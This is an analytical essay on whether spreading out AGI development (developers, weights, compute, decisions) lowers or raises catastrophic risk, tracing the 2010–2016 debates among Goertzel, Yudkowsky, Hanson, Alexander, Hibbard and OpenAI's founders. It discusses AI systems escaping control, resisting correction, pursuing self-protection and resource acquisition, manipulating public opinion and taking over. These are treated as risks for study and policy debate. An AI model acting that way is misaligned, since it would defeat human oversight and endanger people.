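# Does Decentralizing AGI Development Lower or Raise Catastrophic Risk?

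## What decentralized AGI development means and which catastrophes are at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Several companies aim to build one, and since about 2010 people who take the prospect seriously have disagreed about how many groups should have it. Advocates of decentralized development want many independent parties to share the work, because they fear what one group could do with AGI if it had no rivals. Critics, many of them AI safety researchers, expect wide access to give more people dangerous capabilities, speed up the competition, and leave nobody able to halt development. Both camps worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a civilizational scale, including human extinction and permanent tyranny.

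Some of the disagreement is about what "decentralized" means. The word can describe at least four different facts about a technology, and a person can sensibly favour decentralization in one sense while opposing it in another.

### Four things that can be spread out

In the simplest sense, decentralization depends on the number of developers near the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the organizations that build them. The gap between those organizations matters as much as their number, since ten companies a month apart are less concentrated than ten companies of which one is three years ahead. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) objects to concentration in this sense. A handful of large technology companies led development, and OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $1 billion, had 150 employees, with an even smaller team in charge of its language model GPT-3.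 The concern is that AGI would then reflect the moral views of very few people. The opposite extreme from a crowded field is a single project, for which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes guiding principles.

Decentralization also depends on who holds a model's code and weights. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they account for most of a model's capability. Code alone gives outsiders much less, because they would still have to find the data and pay for the training. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) discusses publishing weights as one proposed remedy for concentrated power, and finds an "acute tension" between decentralization on one side and safety, security and human control on the other.

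Decentralization can also mean spreading training over many owners' machines. A few very large computing clusters are easy to find, and a government could use this scarce input as a chokepoint to monitor or limit development. Spreading training out would make that harder. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of open AGI, treats this kind of decentralization as a separate and harder aim than publishing code. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he describes SingularityNET, a project to run AI on a decentralized network, based on the hypothesis that a democratic, decentralized basis is more likely to produce systems capable of advanced ethics. He concedes that declaring a commitment to decentralization is much easier than turning it into a working design.

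Finally, the power to decide what to train, what to release and when to stop can rest with one chief executive, a board, a parliament or the members of a network. Power that is formally dispersed may not stay that way. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), on organizations whose members govern them through software, argues that human institutions tend naturally toward centralization and cites Rome and imperial China. The claim is sweeping, since empires also break up, but it is a good reason to ask who actually decides in an organization that calls itself decentralized.

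AGI development can be decentralized in one way and not in another. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 language model in July 2023, so people all over the world could run and alter it. But Meta alone decided what to train, trained it on its own clusters and wrote the licence, which required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, but each keeps the weights of its leading models to itself. Arguments about the danger of racing can therefore apply to these three companies even though arguments about the danger of published weights do not. Decisions could also be dispersed with only one developer, if many governments voted on what a shared project did.

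### Four routes to catastrophe

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes that AI poses several credible, independent catastrophic risks and that policy should try to avoid all of them. Most of the argument over decentralization concerns four routes to catastrophe.

In misuse by small groups, the system does what its users ask and the users want mass harm, for example with an engineered pathogen. The risk depends on how many people have access, since it takes only one of them to try, and on what everyone else can do in defense. *Against racing to AGI* observes that a safeguard against misuse may hold for years and then fail when the AI systems, the institutions around them or the actors change.

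Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop it, can happen without anyone intending harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that losing control of AIs more powerful than people would be irreversible and likely catastrophic, so developers may be unable to learn by trial and error as engineers usually do. It also reports little scientific consensus on how hard it is to align a system, meaning to get it to pursue what its makers intend, and quotes Anthropic's view that the answer could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. If alignment is easy, the number of developers hardly matters for this risk. If it is hard but feasible, the risk depends heavily on the least careful developer. The appeal of a single project is that it could halt if it noticed it was going wrong, but it would have no rivals to expose its mistakes.

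Rivalry can cause a catastrophe through open conflict or by leading developers to skip precautions to stay ahead. Centralizing development within each country does not remove this danger, because countries would still race each other, and it may make the danger worse. *Keep the Future Human* warns that a large American project would mainly inspire a similar one in China, make international agreements harder and alarm other adversaries such as Russia. The results of formal models of such races depend on details such as how much each team knows about the others.

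The last route is a seizure of power that becomes permanent. *Keep the Future Human* names three groups that could end up with that power: the few corporations that build the systems, governments that use AI to keep themselves in control, and the AI systems themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds lock-in, a political or moral order so entrenched that nobody can change it. Its example is a system trained on the values of the 1960s, which had moral defects that many people at the time would not have recognized.

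Concentration of power also has milder forms, which people on both sides of the debate sometimes fail to distinguish from the catastrophic one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, defines the risk broadly enough to include the unfair distribution of benefits. One of its anonymous experts imagines the three largest AI corporations selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. That would be bad, but a later government might undo it, and it would be catastrophic in the sense used here only if nobody could.

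One of these routes can lead to another. A race can cause a loss of control, and a frightened government can cite the threat of misuse as grounds for taking over. *Against racing to AGI* also lists a gradual takeover by *aligned* AGI, without any malfunction, which falls somewhere between losing control and losing power.

### Singletons, rival powers and the speed of takeoff

The dispute has a precursor among the extropians, a transhumanist movement of the 1990s whose members hoped to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. The Observer (1995) traced part of their outlook to the libertarian ideas of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. They took from Hayek the idea of spontaneous order, in which many people acting independently can produce a working arrangement that nobody designed. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, told fellow transhumanists that powerful technology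 obliged them to accept constraints on how they pursued their goals, and offered spontaneous ordering as one. *The Extropian Principles* turned this into a commitment to "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes". McCluskey (1996), writing on the movement's mailing list (which dated from August 1991, according to More (1996) in *Re: The Extropian Principles*), took up a remark of More's that spontaneous processes can produce results hostile to spontaneous order, such as governments, which implies that free competition may end with a winner who abolishes it.

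The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted to that list. In November 1998, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition of what he called a singleton, and described it as something that would rule out the wasteful race to colonize space that Hanson had pictured. He settled the definition in a short 2006 journal paper. In 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks in blog posts over whether one AI system would suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

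*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify, and a moral code that enforced itself everywhere might. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent powers or AI systems have comparable strength.

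Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, especially dangerous arms races. But he warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". If one state goes bad, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better, but none of these checks would apply to a bad singleton. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanently stable.

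Readers of the 2008 debate were divided in the same way. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts, a reader preferred contending powers "and lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton, because a tyrant would eventually capture the controls and freedom could not be recovered. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, answered that moral uncertainty favours a singleton because it can dissolve itself, while a wave of self-replicating colonizers cannot be recalled. His answer assumes that a singleton would be willing to give up power, which the first reader doubted.

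Both concepts describe the world that results from AGI development, not how people develop it. Development by many groups can still end in a singleton if one of them wins outright. Whether that can happen depends largely on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years. CeSIA's AI safety textbook describes a fast takeoff as capabilities doubling every month, then every week, then every day.

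*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts in which the two disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI is to go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at under 1% and read Yudkowsky as putting it over 10%. Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that keeps its inventions to itself and uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had working hypertext and the computer mouse by 1968, but who lost most of his funding a few years later and displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that the winner's margin shrinks as more information leaks and competitors share more standards.

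Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign its own mind is unlike a team with better tools, because each improvement makes it better at improving itself. He also distinguished three kinds of technological landscape, and sharing discoveries changes the outcome only on the second. On a smooth landscape, nobody dominates, whether or not participants share. On a steeper one, a participant who hoards discoveries pulls ahead through compound gains, and sharing prevents this. On a landscape with cliffs, one further discovery would let its owner take over the world, even if everyone had shared everything until then. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology on the steeper landscape and AI on the one with cliffs.

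Part of Yudkowsky's reason was that AI systems built to different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Hanson thought AI would need an enormous stock of human knowledge, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups with common standards. Today's language models, which absorb vast amounts of human writing and follow broadly similar designs across companies, are closer to Hanson's forecast on this point, but they do not settle whether a system that could do AI research on its own would break away. For Hanson, the crucial issue was time, because the takeoff Yudkowsky expected was much shorter than both one team's usual lead over another and the time others need to react. When Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years, Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky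 thought keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

Each side of the decentralization dispute therefore needs a view on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, a lead of weeks may be decisive, so having many developers offers little protection once one of them reaches AGI, and each has a strong motive to get there first. CeSIA adds that developers may have only one chance to get safety right. Advocates of decentralization count on rivals being able to copy, bargain and retaliate, which a slow takeoff allows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff would also leave time to test systems and bring governments on board, though there would be "no real locus of control" from which anyone could steer.

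### The question in exact form

A change in how AGI is developed can lower one catastrophic risk and raise another, so its effect on the total depends on how large each risk was to begin with. In a hypothetical case, suppose there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, for a total of about 7.8%. If publishing model weights halves the risk of a permanent seizure of power and doubles the risk of misuse, the total rises to about 8.7%. But if the risk of seizure starts at 6% and the others stay at 2%, the same changes lower the total from about 11.5% to about 10.6%. Two people can therefore agree on how publishing weights changes each risk and still disagree on whether to publish them.

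The question therefore has to be asked separately about the number of frontier developers, who holds the code and weights, where training happens, and who makes decisions. If one of these becomes more decentralized while the other three stay the same, which of the four routes become more likely, which become less likely, and does the answer depend on the speed of takeoff?

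## The early argument over open-source AGI, 2010 to 2016

In October 2010, Ben Goertzel was leading OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and readers of his blog were telling him that he would kill everybody if it worked. Many of them took their views from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two years earlier, the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, had provided OpenCog's seed money. Goertzel answered the comments in a long post.

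### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, used the name for the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very likely end the human race. He had looked for a clear argument for this claim and found none, so he assembled one from conversations and online writing. It has four premises:

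1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into something with little or no respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff (a fast one, in which the system keeps improving itself) is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
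4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably "Friendly" AGI, Yudkowsky's word for one that acts for human benefit, would very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if you accept its premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced of it, and he agreed much less with the other three. He took the changes in human values throughout history, and the many forms they already take, as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds on the fourth premise and expected to form one from experiments with early systems.

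Goertzel's reply about values is the weakest of these. The history of changing values is entirely human, so it is weak evidence about a mind built differently. His reply about takeoff is stronger, and his own programme depended on it. He wanted researchers to build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, study their ethics by experiment, and work out a theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. But a collective pause is harder if everyone already has the code. Goertzel saw part of this difficulty. He worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction than about hard takeoffs, and he conceded that such people might also rush to make an early system superhuman.

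He also doubted that anyone could meet the Institute's standard. A proof about a physical computer depends on the known laws of physics, which scientists revise, and requires an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He suspected that any system able to reach high general intelligence on a realistic budget would be somewhat unpredictable. If he was right, requiring a proof before building AGI would in practice prohibit building it. He thought this would give up too much, because AGI might cure diseases and protect people from other technologies.

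### Who gains when the code is public

Goertzel's post was about whether to build AGI, with little on whether to publish it. That December, two commenters on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, argued directly about publication.

The first commenter thought open-source AGI would be disastrous because people who have the code can run it as well as check it for errors. If the code were kept private, a single group would decide whether the safety measures were sufficient. After publication, many groups would each decide for themselves, some would alter the AGI's goals, and the hastiest would win. Bostrom and others later named the general problem the unilateralist's curse. The commenter preferred to let trustworthy people study the code somewhere they could not copy it, but thought even this was risky, since anyone known to have an AGI becomes a target for spies.

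The second commenter thought the main danger was a disreputable organization using machine intelligence to gain a lasting advantage. The commenter argued that sharing code makes it less likely that any party pulls far ahead, and that there would be a race whether or not people shared. Another LessWrong post, *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention*, makes a similar case and credits Robin Hanson with the point that a takeover by one AGI owner is less plausible when many competitors stay close together.

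The first commenter replied that open source protects against such an organization only if four conditions hold, and put a probability on each:

- AGIs never "foom", the forum's word for a sudden runaway growth in capability (0.4).
- Everyone has to share, under rules strict enough that no bad organization can add secret refinements to the public code (0.2).
- Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power at every stage of their development (0.05).
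- Nobody can make an AI more powerful by accepting less stable goals (0.5).

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. They are probably not independent. A foom would break the balance of power, so the third condition can hardly hold without the first. Leaving out the first gives 0.005. However closely the conditions are linked, the chance that all four hold cannot exceed 0.05, the chance of the least likely one. These estimates therefore support the conclusion that open source will not provide complete protection.

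But the second commenter had claimed only that open source *helps* to defend against a takeover. To test that claim, suppose openness removes the risk completely when all four conditions hold, and call the risk in every other case R(open). The total risk with open code is then 0.998 × R(open). Openness is the better policy if this is less than R(closed), the risk with secret code, which means R(open) must be less than about 1.002 times R(closed). The one-in-500 figure therefore has almost no influence on the choice, which depends mainly on whether public code makes takeover more or less likely in the other 499 cases, where at least one condition fails.

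The conditions matter to different degrees in those cases. The second commenter expected some organizations to keep their code secret and complained that a probability of 0.8 for this was too low. He therefore agreed that the sharing condition would fail, but denied that the failure was fatal. Whether he was right depends on who is ahead, because sharing helps those who are behind catch up. Suppose a disreputable organization has a capability of 100 on some scale and each of its rivals has 60. If the rivals pool their work and reach 80, the organization's lead shrinks from 40 to 20, even though it publishes nothing and has little to learn from them. Now suppose the organization is at 60 and a careful group at 100 publishes everything. The organization jumps to 100, and any secret refinement then puts it in the lead.

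The balance condition is stricter than necessary, since a temporary imbalance need not lead to permanent rule if the others have time to recover. The condition on goals can also be relaxed somewhat. A reckless developer who gains a little power from unstable goals can still lose to everyone else combined, though one who doubles its system's power may not. The first condition is the hardest to give up, because rivals offer little protection in a fast takeoff, and publication would then only increase the number of people who could launch an AGI first.

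The two commenters also disagreed about whether the history of software is a guide to AGI. The second pointed out that users who distrust an open-source project can fork it, meaning they copy the code and develop it themselves. Developers had recently done this to create LibreOffice because they feared that Oracle would mistreat the users of the project it had taken over. The first answered that organizations likely to abuse their users do not publish their code, so the good record of open projects does not prove that openness causes good behaviour. The first added that forking gives you decent software of your own but does not stop someone else from using harmful software against you. The second replied that having your own AI can protect you, because people with a capable AI can anticipate attacks and build defenses, while people who face someone else's secret AI without one are probably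 lost. By this point they were arguing about whether defenders with an AGI can stop attackers with the same AGI, which the history of office software cannot settle.

### The trouble with closed groups

Goertzel returned to the question with his Novamente colleague Joel Pitt in a journal article, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). They preferred the open approach but described this as an intuition, and said there were qualitative arguments on both sides that nobody could weigh rigorously. They were sceptical of "self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if their members are genuine saints, and put more trust in the collective intelligence of many people.

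They made two more practical arguments. One came from software development. Linus's law, named after the creator of Linux, is that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone to find. They thought a closed project could hardly get as much criticism, and that outside theorists could not find flaws in a design they had never seen. This is a good reason to expect an open project to produce a better-tested AGI. It is a weaker reason to expect safer use, because once a bug is public, careful users will fix it, but others can keep running the faulty version or exploit the bug.

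The other argument was that secrecy fails. Someone may subvert the leaders of an elite group, outsiders may take its work by force, and a member may defect for money or power or after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that no group can credibly claim to be immune. Secrecy can still limit the spread of the code, since a theft usually gives it to one thief rather than to everyone, as publication would. But the thief may be an intelligence service or a criminal gang, and nobody else would have the system to respond with.

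They admitted that terrorists or other malevolent groups could fork an open AGI project and create something terribly destructive. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of the plentiful public knowledge about dangerous technologies. They thought the reason was sociological: people who join such groups tend not to have learned to turn published science into working devices. They did not claim to know how large this effect was. This pattern is also a poor guide to AGI, because a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks could supply the missing skill.

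The same article ends by recommending that people develop AGI soon, before computing infrastructure is so plentiful that groups with little concern for ethics can rush ahead by brute force. This argument for openness differs from the one about saints and elites. If better hardware will eventually let a careless project succeed, a careful public project has to succeed first, so advocates of open AGI are also racing to build it.

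Goertzel's other 2012 paper fits badly with his suspicion of elites. In it he considers whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", a central surveillance system that would delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Everyone else would have to place great trust in the system's designers, and a Nanny powerful enough to stop every AGI project would be close to a singleton. In his 2010 post, Goertzel had presented the Nanny as something humanity might choose collectively after years of open experiment. This softens the conflict, but he did not explain how humanity would make that choice.

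The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in early 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel complained that when he pressed people at the Institute for the argument behind the Scary Idea, they fell back on the remark about random minds. He thought this was irrelevant because nobody proposed to build a random mind. He and his colleagues meant to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care within society. He recalled that when he told this to Anna Salamon, who had coauthored a paper with Muehlhauser, she answered that even a small chance of destroying humanity called for great caution.

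Muehlhauser publicly conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. The lack of a formal argument in 2012 did not show that the idea was false. Goertzel agreed it was nearly obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. He supported some of his more hopeful claims with intuition alone, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system would tend to drift away from a "stupid" goal like turning the universe into images of Mickey Mouse.

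Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether a powerful AI such as the Nanny would stay as its makers built it. Goertzel thought engineers could build an AI well above human intelligence that was not designed to rewrite itself extensively. Muehlhauser tended to accept the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves because this will make them better at achieving their goals. Omohundro also listed self-protection and acquiring resources among the likely "drives" of such AIs. Goertzel replied that this argument would seem to hold for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources, but not for other arrangements, such as a network of AIs that partly share a mind, and he doubted that the future would be competitive. Yet many advocates of open AGI hope to see separate AIs with separate owners. If Goertzel was right about when the drives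 appear, his defense of openness works only if the AIs cooperate instead of competing.

### OpenAI's founding argument

By 2015, some wealthy people in technology also feared a single winner. In May, Sam Altman, of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. The messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog.

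Altman's plan would distribute the use of AGI but concentrate almost everything else. One organization would build it first, and five people would decide how to use it when it was not obvious what the good of the world required. He also expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

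In its warmer public announcement on December 11, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments from its funders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. It also said AI should extend the wills of individual people and be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

That last phrase has two versions. The copy of the announcement in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), posted on the day of the launch, has "as is possible safely", as does the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day. The copy on OpenAI's website no longer has the word "safely". The launch-day wording makes the amount of sharing depend on OpenAI's judgment about safety.

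Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that, given a choice between many AIs and a small number, he and Altman thought "probably many is good", especially if each AI was tied to an individual's will. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and that humanity restrains its bad members, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the really bad case was one extremely powerful AI that went wrong, or fell into Dr. Evil's hands, with nothing to counteract it.

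In his answer, Altman takes for granted that the well-meaning owners would have systems about as capable as Dr. Evil's and time to respond, and that attacking would not be much easier than defending. Above all, he assumes that the AIs would do what their owners want.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The best-known criticism of this plan, *Should AI Be Open?*, appeared six days after the launch on Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander imagined a group in the 1920s so afraid that one country would monopolize nuclear weapons that it designed a bomb anyone could make from car parts. If the builder made a mistake, the bomb would destroy a hemisphere. The group mailed the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres had been destroyed.

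Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil was the wrong one, because if anyone had usable control over the first superintelligence, that would already be better than people had a right to expect. He instead imagined a race between two other developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he tests his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his principles before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download and run them at once, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

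The argument depends on two assumptions, and Alexander defended both. The first was that a hard takeoff is plausible. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with sharp spears, but people needed only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that most of the practically important differences in intelligence lie within a narrow range that AI might cross very quickly. The comparison is suggestive, but much of what people achieved after the spear came from knowledge accumulated over generations, which an AI would also have to absorb or discover.

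The second assumption was that advanced AI is hard to control. Computers do what programmers tell them to do, which often differs from what the programmers meant. After years of refinement by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally told people to drive off cliffs. Google can fix such errors, but a system more powerful than its makers might resist correction, as people would if aliens arrived and told them they were supposed to eat their children.

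Alexander agreed that if takeoff is slow and control is easy, openness keeps any one owner from gaining too much power, but he thought the benefit would be small. Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft when it looked unbeatable, and governments break up companies that grow too strong. A company could overpower the state only in a fast takeoff, when its AI grew too quickly for the state to notice and react. If AIs could grow that fast and still obey their owners, he argued, Dr. Evil would be a serious threat and there would be no reason to send him the research.

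This is a strong reply to the claim that openness prevents a company from taking over. It is much weaker against the worry that a government will use AI to entrench itself, because Alexander relied on the government to be the check. He also treated a takeover by Google as minor compared with extinction, and suggested that its cofounder Larry Page might make a tolerable ruler. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would disagree, and could accept some risk of a Dr. Amoral to avoid tyranny.

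### Replies from the advocates of transparency

A few months later Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with Goertzel and others, published an article and petition called "Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence". They wanted the public to know what AI systems were for and how they worked, and they called for open-source AI as part of this. Hibbard had also argued, in *Open Source AI*, that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. Hibbard and Goertzel each replied to critics of the petition who cited Alexander, and they defended openness in quite different ways.

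Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued against a fast takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and to use them fairly efficiently, so neither the resources nor the efficiency could suddenly multiply. An AI also needs time to gain knowledge by interacting with the world. He also noted that across a ten-thousandfold range of brain volume in mammals, the number of steps needed to link one neuron with another stays at about 2.6, because larger brains have more connections per neuron. If AI resembles brains in this respect, adding neurons takes steadily more resources. That is a big assumption, and his argument from computing resources is stronger.

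Hibbard concluded from the slow takeoff that Dr. Amoral would find it hard to hide a project large enough to reach human-level AI, because it would use so much computing power and interact so much with the world. Governments could detect and stop it, provided that public opinion overwhelmingly demanded transparency. Goertzel and Pitt had taken nearly the opposite view in 2012, when they wrote that a country secretly breaking an international ban on AGI would be much harder to catch than one testing nuclear weapons. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about hardware. Hibbard's plan depends on AGI requiring a huge installation that governments can detect, and on a government willing to act in every country that has one.

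Hibbard also rejected Alexander's picture of a slow takeoff with many roughly equal AIs. He argued that the first systems would earn money that would buy more intelligence, increasing their lead. He expected a few large AIs to shape the world, and he most feared social manipulation, in which systems that talk with millions of people subtly steer their opinions for paying clients. He thought public code would let outsiders see this happening, and cited Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to misrepresent what its emissions software did. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good.

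Hibbard and Altman thus favored openness for different reasons. If only a few institutions can run the system, publishing the code does not give everyone an AGI, but mainly lets people inspect what those institutions are doing. This does not obviously require release to the whole world, since independent inspectors with access to the system could also have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

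Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, conceded to critics that any particular AGI system might well be safer with a chosen, beneficial group. But he thought they had missed that openness affects which system gets built. He expected a diverse community without commercial goals to build a more robust and beneficial AGI than a company whose aims lead its staff to overlook both risks and promising directions. He compared AGI to the core of an operating system, a technically subtle kind of software that open projects had been good at.

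His argument depended on how AGI will arrive. He agreed there was a reasonable case for secrecy if one simple trick gives whoever knows it a dramatic advantage, assuming that people trust whoever holds the secret. But he expected AGI to emerge from many components over years of incremental work. He argued that large companies have too much staff turnover to keep such a system secret for long, and that it is the kind of system to which a large community can contribute most.

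Goertzel then asked his readers to compare three chances: that a nasty group gets hold of an AGI and things go wrong, that a well-meaning group does, and that a group with narrow commercial or military goals does. He conceded that openness would seem to raise the first but suspected that secrecy raised the other two, especially the third. The list is useful, but it omits that all three groups would have a public AGI at once, while perhaps only one would have a secret AGI.

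Suppose, hypothetically, that a secret AGI ends up with a nasty group 5% of the time, a well-meaning group 25% of the time and a narrow one 70% of the time, and that the chance of disaster in their hands is 80%, 20% and 30% respectively. The overall risk is 4% + 5% + 21% = 30%. Now suppose that openness improves the design enough to halve each group's chance of disaster, to 40%, 10% and 15%. If all three groups run it and their chances are independent, the overall risk is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.85), or about 54%. On these numbers, the better design would have to cut each group's risk to about a quarter for the overall risk to match the secret case. The calculation leaves out any help the groups give one another in stopping a disaster, which is the benefit Altman was counting on. Goertzel is probably right that openness improves the design to some degree, but without that help the improvement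 would have to be very large to lower the overall risk.

Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought complete secrecy and complete openness both seemed really bad, and proposed different rules for different kinds of information. She reported Bostrom's conclusion that openness about goals and forecasts is probably good, while openness about technical work helps in the short term but may intensify a race later. Papers and data seemed less dangerous to her than code, since it is hard to reconstruct a program from a paper. She thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe. But a developer could publish the part that specifies the system's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them, so that the public could check whose values it served.

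This would suit an AGI whose goal is written in readable code. Today's language models acquire much of their behaviour from training data and human feedback, and their mathematical training objective is a poor guide to the values they end up with. Her larger point, that the answer can differ for papers, data, code and plans, still holds.

### How OpenAI became less open

Alexander's essay had reached OpenAI's founders well before these replies appeared. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk a link to it, warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied within an hour. He restated the worry accurately and offered no counterargument: if takeoff is fast and safety makes an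 AI harder to build, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

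Sutskever's message defends a weaker position than the founding argument. Altman had told Levy that everything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that this would make the future safer. In Sutskever's version, the public gets the benefits, but the organization keeps the means of producing them. This does not ensure that many independent AIs exist to restrain a bad one, so it no longer answers the question about Dr. Evil. It also does not prevent a few people from holding the power to decide.

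The change appeared more slowly in public. On March 20, in his reply to the critics, Goertzel cited OpenAI as evidence that open projects could be well funded and that some people were too rich for big companies to buy. Early on March 21, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, sent Musk draft answers for a magazine's fact checker. One was that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be in the longer term, for instance if a technology was potentially dangerous. In another, Brockman repeated the hope that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, and added that he would not claim to have all the answers. Musk approved both.

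According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realized in early 2017 that AGI would require vast computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. The nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI later published a timeline quoting Sutskever's July 2017 estimate that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. By the end of 2017, Musk and the other leaders had agreed to create a for-profit company and were arguing about who would run it. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and that the others refused because they believed no individual should have absolute control. Musk left in February 2018. Microsoft invested later, and OpenAI's leading models are now closed.

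The cost of computing also undermines an assumption both sides had made since 2010. The LessWrong commenters, Alexander and Altman all wrote as though whoever had the code had the AGI. If outsiders must also pay billions of dollars for training, both Dr. Amoral and Altman's many good people need very rich backers, which makes openness less dangerous than Alexander feared and less protective than Altman hoped. Sutskever in his email and Hibbard in his reply had both noticed that hardware would be a limit, though it matters much less once a developer publishes trained weights.

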